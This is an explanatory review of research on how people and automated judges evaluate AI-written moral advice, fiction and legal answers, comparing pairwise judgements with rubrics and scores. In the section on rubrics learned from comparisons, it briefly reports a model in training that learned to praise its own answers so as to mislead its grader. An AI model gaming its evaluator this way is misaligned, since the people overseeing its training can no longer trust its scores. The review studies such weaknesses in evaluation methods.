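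Three blinded panels judged the advice: 100 lay people from Prolific (a website that recruits paid study participants), 69 MBA students at Wharton, and 17 experts, mostly academics and the rest clergy. Some judges rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7, and their ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. The others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. Lay people chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. The MBA students preferred it by 135 verdicts to 128 and the experts by 61 to 49, but neither lead was statistically significant.

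The experts' 110 verdicts came from only 11 people, and the margin of error allows for a true preference for GPT-4 of anywhere from 34% to 75%. A moderate preference in either direction could easily have gone undetected, as could two groups of experts with opposite preferences. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, therefore slightly overstated the result when it reported that even ethics professors and clergy couldn't tell which advice was more useful. The study does make it unlikely that experts strongly prefer Appiah's advice, which is a notable result for a model from 2023.

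Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, made a similar comparison with lay judges and a later model, GPT-4o. According to Meincke and colleagues, people rated the model's advice above both Appiah's and that of a representative sample of the public on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. One weakness is that the model's training data may have included some of his columns.

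### What people do when they know or guess the source

In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 lay people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. The second group read both replies with the sources labelled, and preferred Appiah's 53.2% of the time. The third group read the same replies without labels and preferred Appiah's 46.3% of the time.

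The groups answered different questions, so the results don't show that people get over their dislike of AI advice once they see how good it is. The first group said whom they wanted advice from, while the other two said which advice was more useful. Someone could, without contradiction, want a human adviser and think that ChatGPT had written the more useful reply. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording may explain part of the drop. The 46.3% doesn't measure aversion to AI, because those participants didn't know which reply was the AI's.

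The comparison between the second and third groups is much cleaner because they saw the same replies and answered the same question. Labels shifted about 7% of choices towards Appiah, a modest effect but enough to change which source won.

On four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose AI less often when they could read its reply than when they could only imagine it. These four dilemmas were less emotional than the rest (one was about whether to move unattended beach gear), and Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

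Other experiments have found similar effects, though not on every measure. *Me vs. the machine?* gave all participants advice written by ChatGPT but told some of them that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* tested advice on personal and societal challenges and found the more limited effect described in its title.

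Judges can still guess which answer came from an AI when the answers are unlabelled. In a moral Turing test, people read moral judgements by humans and machines and try to tell which are which. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran an early one with GPT-4. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 286 American adults compared ten pairs of explanations of why something was right or wrong, such as wearing a ripped T-shirt to one's mother's funeral. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and rational than those of college-educated adults. They were then told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, and they identified it about 80% of the time.

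Aharoni suggests that participants recognized GPT-4's answers because they were too good. That may be part of the reason, but the clues participants mentioned most were word choice and length, which about 70% cited. GPT-4 was not told to imitate a human writer, unlike the model in the Wharton study, where almost all the experts said they found it hard to guess the source.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how such guesses relate to agreement. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but right less than 75% of the time. Overall, they didn't prefer the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral scenarios they favoured the model's. But they agreed less with judgements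 they believed an AI had made, even when a person had made them.

Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so disagreement could also cause the belief that a machine wrote the text. Someone who finds a justification cold may disagree with it and then conclude that it came from a machine. The study's results on cost-benefit reasoning would also fit this explanation, since words such as "lives" and "save" influenced both guesses and agreement. Randomly labeling advice as AI-written avoids this problem and still lowers people's opinion of the advice, so some of the bias is probably real. If so, a weaker form of it also affects verdicts in blind studies of moral advice, and the models' writing may be slightly more appealing than their win rates suggest.

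### Philosophers, lay people and irrelevant details

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested moral reasoning step by step, whereas comparisons using columns like Appiah's test a whole reply at once. Six models and a group of lay people responded to short stories about dilemmas. For each story, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each one mattered, reached a conclusion, and identified what further information would be useful. Blinded lay judges then compared two responses at a time and chose a winner for each step.

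The first experiment used 12 stories from published research and 590 judges. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any step. GPT-4o did best, and its score for spotting relevant features was equivalent to winning 58% of comparisons with lay people. The second experiment used 12 new stories, and the models lost their advantage in spotting relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on this step fell to the equivalent of a 41% win rate, and two other models also did significantly worse than lay people. The remaining three did about as well as lay people. The models and lay people did not differ significantly in explaining reasons or reaching conclusions.

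Kilov and colleagues think the models struggled because the new stories included irrelevant details. Writers of published stories tend to do some of the moral reasoning for the reader. They leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs like "steal" and end with an explicit choice. Kilov and colleagues call this pre-highlighting in a longer version of the paper from 2025. In one story from the first experiment, a policeman called Thanh "faces a moral dilemma" because a project to remove graffiti would cover up murals with artistic value. Almost every detail matters, and the story states that there is a problem. A model can do well on such a story by repeating most of it. If the story also mentions the weather and the furniture, the same approach produces a list full of trivia.

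This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because too much changed at once. The new stories had less loaded language, and the models couldn't have seen them in training. A different group of lay people wrote the human responses, and since the models' scores are relative to that group, better human writers would have made every model look worse. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each story but used each model's first response, so the human baseline was stronger than an ordinary person's response.

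The second experiment also included responses from professional philosophers, and the judges didn't rate them significantly above the lay people's on any step. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help in ways that lay judges don't notice. Having philosophers judge the same responses would help decide between these explanations.

The judges' agreement was not very high either. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of them sided with the majority on each question, but if eight judges decided by tossing coins, the average would still be 64%. A simulation by Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was clearly better than chance, but the difference was only about nine percentage points.

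Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the paper, has since questioned this kind of evidence in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calling the dataset too small and saying that irrelevant factors like length and style often sway raters' preferences. For a larger follow-up, Lazar's group generated 1,000 cases and had models list the relevant features of each, first in a clean version and then with distracting material added. The lists hardly changed, except for those from a very small model.

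This is decent evidence that clutter doesn't confuse current models. But the test only checks whether a model's list stays the same, and a model could give the same poor list twice. Lazar also acknowledges that the test may not be sensitive enough. Scoring the answers against criteria written by philosophers, as the MoReBench benchmark does, would test quality more directly, but the results would depend on how good the criteria are.

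### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

Early studies of fiction suggested that experts disliked AI stories. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* (2023) complained that characters appeared and then vanished without affecting the plot, and that dialogue lacked subtext. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed those experts' ratings along with four other datasets. The *Art or Artifice?* experts had preferred the AI story in 2.16% of comparisons, while business students rating film synopses in another dataset preferred the AI synopsis in 57.59%.

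The two groups read different texts, however. The experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*, while the students compared AI synopses with the work of average writers. To separate taste from material, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text and built a statistical model of each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters that largely matched expertise, although the analysis didn't use expertise to group them. Lay readers' preferences depended more on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while experts' depended more on themes, rhythm and changes in emotional tone. But each reader had judged only one dataset, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

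In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave expert and lay readers the same pairs of passages. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. They wrote up to 450 words for $75, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions.

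The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further on a set of examples. For each of 30 living authors, they cut the author's complete works into short passages, had a model summarise each passage, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passages the writers were imitating.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. They chose the better-written excerpt in each pair and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style.

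| How often judges chose the AI's excerpt | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary prompt, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned model's style corresponds to a win rate of 74%. Reading 8.16 as the AI's odds of winning would give 89%, but the ratio is the AI's odds (about 2.8 to 1) divided by the human's (about 1 to 2.8), so it counts the same advantage twice. The table's percentages for ordinary prompts come from reversing this calculation.

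With ordinary prompts, the trained writers strongly preferred human prose, while the lay readers mildly preferred the AI's. With fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose, possibly because fine-tuning removed the signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers liked those with high detection scores much less, while lay readers' preferences hardly varied with the score. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The trained writers may have disliked the prose on its merits, or recognised it as AI writing and marked it down.

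The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the human writers because it had trained on everything the author had published, while they worked mainly from 20 passages. Imitating a page of someone else's prose is also a limited test of a writer, since it doesn't require a plot or a voice of one's own. The results don't show whether readers would prefer a whole AI novel.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results with 131 lay judges. But the 28 writers, the 50 authors and the models all match, so this appears to be the same experiment and not a replication. By majority vote on each pair, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases with ordinary prompts, and the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning.

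The best independent evidence is a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. This is close to the lay result for ordinary prompts, although people who take a quiz about AI writing may not be typical readers. The quiz didn't test the experts' change of mind, and the evidence for that still comes from 28 people and 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models.

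### When experts and lay readers disagree

Expert and lay readers give different reasons for their choices when asked which text is better, and they seem to mean different things by "better". Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar difference between literary experts and occasional readers of very short Spanish fiction.

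Pooling expert and lay verdicts is a bad idea because the result depends on how many of each are on the panel. Each pair in the ordinary-prompt condition had 19 lay judges and three trained writers. The AI wins 53% of comparisons on writing quality if every verdict counts equally, but 42% if the two groups get equal weight. With separate results, people can use the one that suits their purpose. A company selling light fiction should probably care more about lay readers, and a literary magazine about experts.

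Experts agree with one another more than lay readers do, which is one reason to trust them, but the average preference of a large lay panel can be nearly as repeatable as that of a few experts. On the quality of prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and only 0.08 among lay readers. The general Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k judges as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. If we use kappa for r, 19 lay readers have a reliability of 0.62 and three trained writers have 0.68.

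A better argument is that experts have read more. A phrase seems like a cliché only to someone who has seen it many times, and a reader who enjoys one AI excerpt might be bored by the tenth. Experts in *Art or Artifice?* noticed the same words and phrases recurring across AI stories, which a lay reader who sees a single pair cannot notice.

However, experts may agree because they went to similar schools. The trained writers all lived in the United States and were aged 25 to 35. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. The members of a 1955 panel might have agreed strongly among themselves, and so might the members of a 1975 panel, even if the two panels disagreed with each other.

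Philosophers may be good judges of moral advice because they know more of the standard objections and should be better at catching a bad argument. But people who have to live with the advice know things about it that philosophers may not, such as whether they could follow it. The law professors in the contracts study could appeal to a body of law, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether to forgive an unfaithful husband.

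### Is the preferred answer better?

For fiction, there is a fairly strong argument that readers' preference is a measure of quality. If careful readers don't know who wrote two passages and consistently enjoy one more, it is hard to say what would make the other better written. Some of the trained writers resisted this conclusion. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after revealing which excerpts were the AI's. Many had lost confidence in their own taste, and some now saw the value of writing in the process and the intention behind it.

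Readers often care where a text came from, so they may have good reason to change their verdict when they learn who wrote it. A memoir, for example, loses much of its value if the events never happened, even though every sentence is the same. Blind verdicts are good evidence about the prose, but they don't settle how much a reader should care that a person wrote it.

Judges' preferences are a less reliable guide to quality when the answers are moral advice. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah thought GPT-4 succeeded because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". Advice close to the average opinion will please most judges whether or not it is right. In a society that accepted slavery, advice that took slavery for granted would probably have won most comparisons.

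But the same objection applies to human advice columnists, who also have readers to please. Much of the evidence we have about moral questions is the considered judgement of careful people, and it would be strange to dismiss that evidence only when they prefer GPT-4's advice to Appiah's.

Lazar suggests a more modest standard, that an answer should be reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range. Judges don't have to decide which answer is true under this standard, and they may find it easier to agree on. Appiah's point still partly applies, though, because what is socially acceptable also depends on the society.

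Lazar also wants a model's answers to make sense together, and warns that current models can easily justify any side of a problem. Suppose a model tells one person to report a colleague's lie and tells another, in nearly the same situation, to keep quiet. If both replies are well written, the model could win both comparisons, and no judge would see the contradiction. To catch it, judges would have to compare sets of answers to related dilemmas instead of one answer at a time.

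## Pairwise comparison tested against rubrics and scores

Most of the studies of legal answers, moral advice and fiction used only comparisons, so they can't show whether scoring would have worked better. The Wharton study of moral advice used both methods, and only the comparisons showed that lay people preferred GPT-4's advice. This suggests that comparison is more sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the judges were responding to quality or to something else. To find out, researchers need pairs in which they have independent grounds for thinking that one answer is better.

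### Lawyers who used both methods

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate better and worse answers to 30 legal tasks. The tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Sixteen involve transactions, such as rewriting an indemnification clause to favour the client, and 14 involve litigation, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. Claude wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three quality levels. The prompts differed only in whether they asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity.

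A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the resulting differences realistic. The researchers kept the levels fairly close so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69 times out of 100.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer read one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. Harvey's legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with points for content and style and penalties for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

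| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order, one lawyer at a time | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The comparisons did better on both measures, but their advantage looks much larger on one because it pools the judgements of many lawyers. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the better level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. If each picks it 54.2% of the time, a majority will pick it only about 64% of the time. A gap of 13 percentage points between individual judgements becomes a gap of about 29 points between panels.

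The actual results are close to this. Pooled comparisons put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 29 of the 30 tasks, and pooled rubric scores did so on 17. Rank correlation widens the gap further because it runs from −1 to 1. With only three levels to rank, a random order scores 0 on average, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a perfect score to 0.5. The 0.908 therefore applies to a large panel, and someone who plans to ask one lawyer should expect something closer to 67%.

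Adding more judges can't fix a rubric that measures the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues point out that average rubric scores settle on the order the rubric rewards, which may not be the intended one. When they compared excellent and intermediate answers criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of them and fewer in 10.5%. Most criteria apparently asked for content that was either present in answers at every level or missing from all of them.

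The lawyers didn't agree much about the comparisons either. A lawyer's choice of level matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, but two individual lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. Judges who independently chose the higher level on 67% of pairs would agree about 56% of the time. So the lawyers' agreement shows no sign of a shared standard beyond a common tendency to favour the higher level. But they usually read different versions of the answers, which may explain some of their disagreements.

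The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while the three with three years or less chose it in 74.6%. These groups are small, but if the prompted levels measured legal quality well, we would expect senior lawyers to recognise them at least as well as beginners do. The senior lawyers may have wanted something the prompts didn't ask for, such as brevity.

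### How much of it was length?

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A program that always chose the longer answer would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did, so recovering it is weak evidence of good legal judgement.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these comparisons in the original study but won only 43.7% after the rewrite.

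The researchers then split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the advantage above chance, with a wide margin of error of roughly 44% to 94%. The calculation assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that matters. The second assumption is doubtful. An "intermediate" answer with hundreds of extra words may contain more useful analysis, and the lawyers would then be right to like it more. If the extra words are padding, the equations understate the effect of length.

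The equations imply that the excellent answer would have won 57% of the time if the two answers had been equally long. That is only a little above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the figures come from different sets of comparisons and rubric scores may depend on length too. Length may also explain the lawyers' speed, since seeing which memo is longer is quicker than checking both.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. The prompts may also have left stylistic traces that a reader could notice without engaging with the law. Better rubrics might have produced better results. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) adds that nobody had checked these rubrics against answers that people had already graded.

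Automated judges had the same difficulty with the rubrics. All eight that the researchers tested recovered the intended order better by comparing answers. GPT-5.4 was 59.9% accurate with comparisons and 42.7% accurate with rubrics, below the 50% expected from chance. With rubrics, it gave better answers more points (averaging 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 for the three levels) but also larger penalties (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the "excellent" answers had the lowest average total.

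Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The penalties may still be justified, because longer answers have more room for errors. If the "excellent" answers did contain more errors, a client might prefer the order the rubric gave with the penalties.

### When comparing misleads an automated judge

The length reversal suggests that comparison makes judges more sensitive to any visible difference between two answers. This helps when the difference correlates with quality, as length did in the original study, and hurts when it doesn't.

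In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested five automated judges on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. Each judge either compared the two answers directly or scored them separately, with the higher score winning. The researchers counted how often the result matched the human verdict.

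| Judge | MT-Bench: scoring | MT-Bench: comparing | LLMBar: scoring | LLMBar: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |

Comparing was better than scoring on ordinary pairs for every judge except the small Llama-3.1-8B, but scoring was better on the deceptive pairs for all five judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing the deceptive answers, so the attractive answer was misleading it. The drop was much smaller for GPT-4o, the strongest judge (87.8% to 85.9%). All of these judges are old, and current ones may lose even less, but the trend is based on five models.

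Jeong and colleagues asked the judges for an explanation before each verdict and read 100 explanations that had led to wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway. The researchers propose a remedy called PREPAIR, in which the judge first writes a critique of each answer without seeing the other, then compares the answers with both critiques in view. On the deceptive pairs, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 36.1% to 54.2% and of Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 70.8%, with little change on MT-Bench. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same critiques with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 37.6%, so most of the benefit came from reading each answer alone.

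Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the effect of style more directly. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one a judge preferred. Then they told a model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, but to keep all its facts and mistakes. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, and 9% when it scored each answer from 1 to 7. The four judges were open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and their size made little difference.

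Some of these reversals may have been justified, because a rewrite by a capable model could make a clumsy answer clearer. Scores may also look robust only because they are insensitive, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would produce no reversals.

A second experiment addresses both worries. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". When two answers both followed every rule, scoring judges gave them equal marks 85% to 93% of the time, while comparing judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties. When one answer broke a rule but sounded confident, comparing judges became much worse at spotting the broken rule, while scoring judges still spotted it about as well as before.

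This is good evidence against using comparison to check formatting. It is weaker evidence against using comparison to judge a legal memo or a reply about pigs, where tone can be part of the quality. Flattery probably makes a reply to a moral dilemma worse, but confidence may make it better or worse, depending on whether the argument justifies the confidence.

### Rankings on questions that do have answers

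A biased verdict on one pair doesn't necessarily produce a wrong ranking of models. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* on five benchmarks with answer keys, including graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. They removed any multiple-choice options, hid the key from the judge and asked it to pick, from two answers, the one it was more confident was correct. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

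On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, 20% were in the wrong order. The judge there, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. Comparing answers still worked better than asking the same judge to mark each one right or wrong, which put 38.2% of pairs in the wrong order. With a strong judge, o3, marking answers individually was at least as good. Comparison therefore seems most useful when the questions are too hard for the judge, though one of the four weak judges was an exception.

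It is surprising that this works, since in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong. Using only those comparisons, Remeli and Hardt still ordered 84% of the pairs of models correctly. One explanation is a fault they call echo, in which a model repeats itself instead of stopping after its final answer. Less accurate models do this more often. Adding echo to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong, but made no clear difference when only one was correct.

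So the judge relied on correctness when it could see it and on tidiness when it couldn't, and tidiness happened to be correlated with accuracy. On a question with no correct answer, such as the one about pigs, the judge can never rely on the key facts being right. It might still recognise a better argument, but if it can't, the quality of its choice depends on whether the cues it uses instead are correlated with good reasoning.

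These cues probably do reflect ability when models differ widely in it. The models in this study ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4, and the researchers removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. A model that keeps generating text after its answer should have ended is unlikely to reason well about ethics. Two leading models will both avoid such obvious faults, so the remaining cues may be matters of style. Developers could also train a model to imitate the winning style without improving its ability, which the study didn't test. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result extends to open-ended tasks.

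The effect of pooling, which also explained the lawyers' results, does carry over. Many weak verdicts can add up to a good ranking as long as their errors don't consistently favour particular models. However, a ranking can't show whether even the best model is good.

### What does a rubric score of 70% mean?

Rubrics seem to avoid that last problem by scoring each answer separately. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, shows how hard the score can be to interpret. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, and philosophers wrote a rubric for each, usually with 10 to 30 weighted criteria. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and an automated judge decides whether it meets each criterion. Strong models score around 60% to 75%.

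We can't tell whether a model's 70% is better or worse than an expert would do, because nobody had a philosopher write an analysis and scored it in the same way. Suppose two philosophers each write a good essay on experiments with pigs. One discusses consent and the moral status of animals, and the other discusses the expected medical benefits and the duties of laboratories. A rubric based on the first essay might give the second 50%, so 70% isn't necessarily a mediocre score.

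Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tried to make the comparison fairer by having models write rubrics, as the philosophers had. For 100 of the dilemmas, they measured how much of each human rubric the model's rubric covered. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. The models' ordinary analyses had scored 68% to 72% against the same rubrics. So the models could list many considerations that they left out of their essays, and even a good essay has to leave some out.

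But the 89% also lacks a human baseline, because nobody measured how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would cover. The test may also be too easy, since Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2%. A long list of generic considerations will match many criteria, and listing considerations is easier than weighing them.

Zhu and Lazar also found that the wording of criteria strongly affects scores. Many human-written criteria combined several demands, for example that a response be both "suitable and humane", or required a point to be made in a particular way, although the benchmark's instructions had asked for criteria that most good responses would meet. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the 11,450 criteria too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

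The experiment shows that a rubric's author can move the score by 18 points through wording alone, so a percentage by itself is weak evidence of how well a model reasons. It doesn't establish that 89.3 is the right score. Both models that loosened the criteria were among the 13 whose scores went up, and easier criteria would raise any model's score. The rewritten rubrics also separate the models less, with a range of 7.6 points instead of 11.7. Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0, less than a point below GPT-5.4.

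The obvious remedy is to have philosophers write analyses under the same conditions as the models and score both sets with the same rubric. A blind comparison of the same analyses would be a useful check, because the rubric's wording couldn't affect the result.

### Trials with real students

Student work has an advantage over answers that a model was prompted to write at a given level, because it varies in all the ways real writing does. Much of the enthusiasm for comparison in schools comes from No More Marking, a company with an obvious interest in the method. The company cites research by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, as showing that comparison is as accurate as having two people mark every script and takes half the time. The company also reports that its automated judges agree with people about 80% of the time, while people agree with each other about 85% of the time, and it recommends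 that schools leave 90% of the judging to the automated judges. It says its earlier trials of automated marking with a rubric were disappointing, with occasional large errors it couldn't explain.

These claims are plausible and fit the lawyers' results, but the company is summarizing evidence for its own product, which is a reason for some caution. The result also depends on which rubric is used to test pairwise comparison. A reader who commented on the company's article blamed the poor record of marking on badly written rubrics, with descriptions that even teachers can barely understand.

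Evidence from law exams gives the commenter some support. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which a detailed grading scheme narrowed the spread between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94. Nagl also reports a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student scripts from four American law finals. GPT-5 came closer to the professor's grades with the professor's rubric than with a simple prompt, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric didn't improve the match further. The rubric probably had an advantage because the professor who wrote it also set the grades, but the finding should still be weighed against the lawyers' results.

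Pairwise comparison may not save time when there are many answers to grade. If we grade 100 legal answers with ten comparisons per answer, as Kinnear and colleagues advise, the 1,000 comparisons take 32 hours at the lawyers' median time of 1.92 minutes. Scoring each answer once with a rubric, at 4.73 minutes, takes about 8 hours, and scoring each twice takes about 16. For ten comparisons per answer to take half as long as scoring each answer twice, a comparison has to take a tenth as long as a rubric score. That may be possible for a child's story, which a teacher can read quickly, but it isn't for a legal memo. The lawyers saved time because each task had only three answers, which make only three pairs.

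Exams also need more than a ranking. Nagl points out that German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and that a defensible solution must not be marked wrong merely because it differs from the expected one. A judge who only picks the better of two scripts gives no reasons, and a script's rank depends on which other scripts it is compared with. Nagl therefore prefers rubrics for exams and thinks comparison suits leaderboards better, but notes that nobody has tested anchored comparisons in which judges give a reason for each criterion.

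### Rubrics learned from comparisons

A rubric written in advance tends to describe a good answer in general. If both answers are clear and complete, criteria for clarity and completeness can't distinguish between them, which is probably part of why the answers tied on so many of the lawyers' criteria. Several groups have therefore tried to extract criteria from comparisons.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, started with about 36,600 pairs in which people had preferred one answer. They showed a model each pair and asked what criterion would tell the two apart, then collected the results in a shared bank. A small program learned which criteria matter for which prompts and how much weight each deserves. For a new pair, a judge checks the six most relevant criteria, and the system adds up the results:

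F = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

Here αᵢ is how relevant criterion i is to the prompt, wᵢ is its general weight, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict on that criterion. The verdict is 1 if only the first answer meets the criterion, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do, plus or minus 0.25 depending on which answer the judge thinks does better on it. The first answer wins if F is positive. During training, the researchers looked for pairs that the system judged wrongly or only narrowly got right, and added criteria to tell those answers apart.

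They tested the method on RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. With the same judging model throughout, direct comparison agreed with people's preferences 55.2% of the time. Rubrics that the judge wrote raised this to 59.0%, the learned criteria to 82.8%, and rubrics that people wrote for each prompt to 83.1%. The judge could evidently apply good criteria but was bad at generating them. People's rubrics were still clearly better on safety questions (92.5% against 83.8%), where the distinctions that matter are rare.

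*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) uses comparisons to update a rubric while a model trains on it. A model trained on a fixed rubric will find ways to score well that the rubric's author didn't foresee. In one earlier case, a model learned to praise its own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and this often misled the grader. At each step, the new method compares replies from the model in training with replies from an earlier version. Another model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into new criteria, about eight per prompt. This improved results by up to 8% over training on the fixed rubric.

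Both methods make comparison easier to audit, since anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But criteria learned from people's preferences will reproduce their biases. If the lawyers preferred longer memos just for their length, a system trained on their verdicts could learn "covers the subject in more detail" as a mark of quality, and the preference for length would then look like a professional standard.

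Judges may fall into opposing camps on moral questions, so learning a separate set of criteria from each camp would probably be better. The camps might share most of their criteria for a good argument and disagree only about how much an animal's suffering counts.

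## How closely automated judges agree with people

Most leaderboards rely on an automated judge, and so do the systems that learn rubrics from comparisons. The judge's verdicts can replace people's only if they are close to what people would have chosen, or if researchers know how large the difference is and can correct for it.

### From a prompt to a verdict

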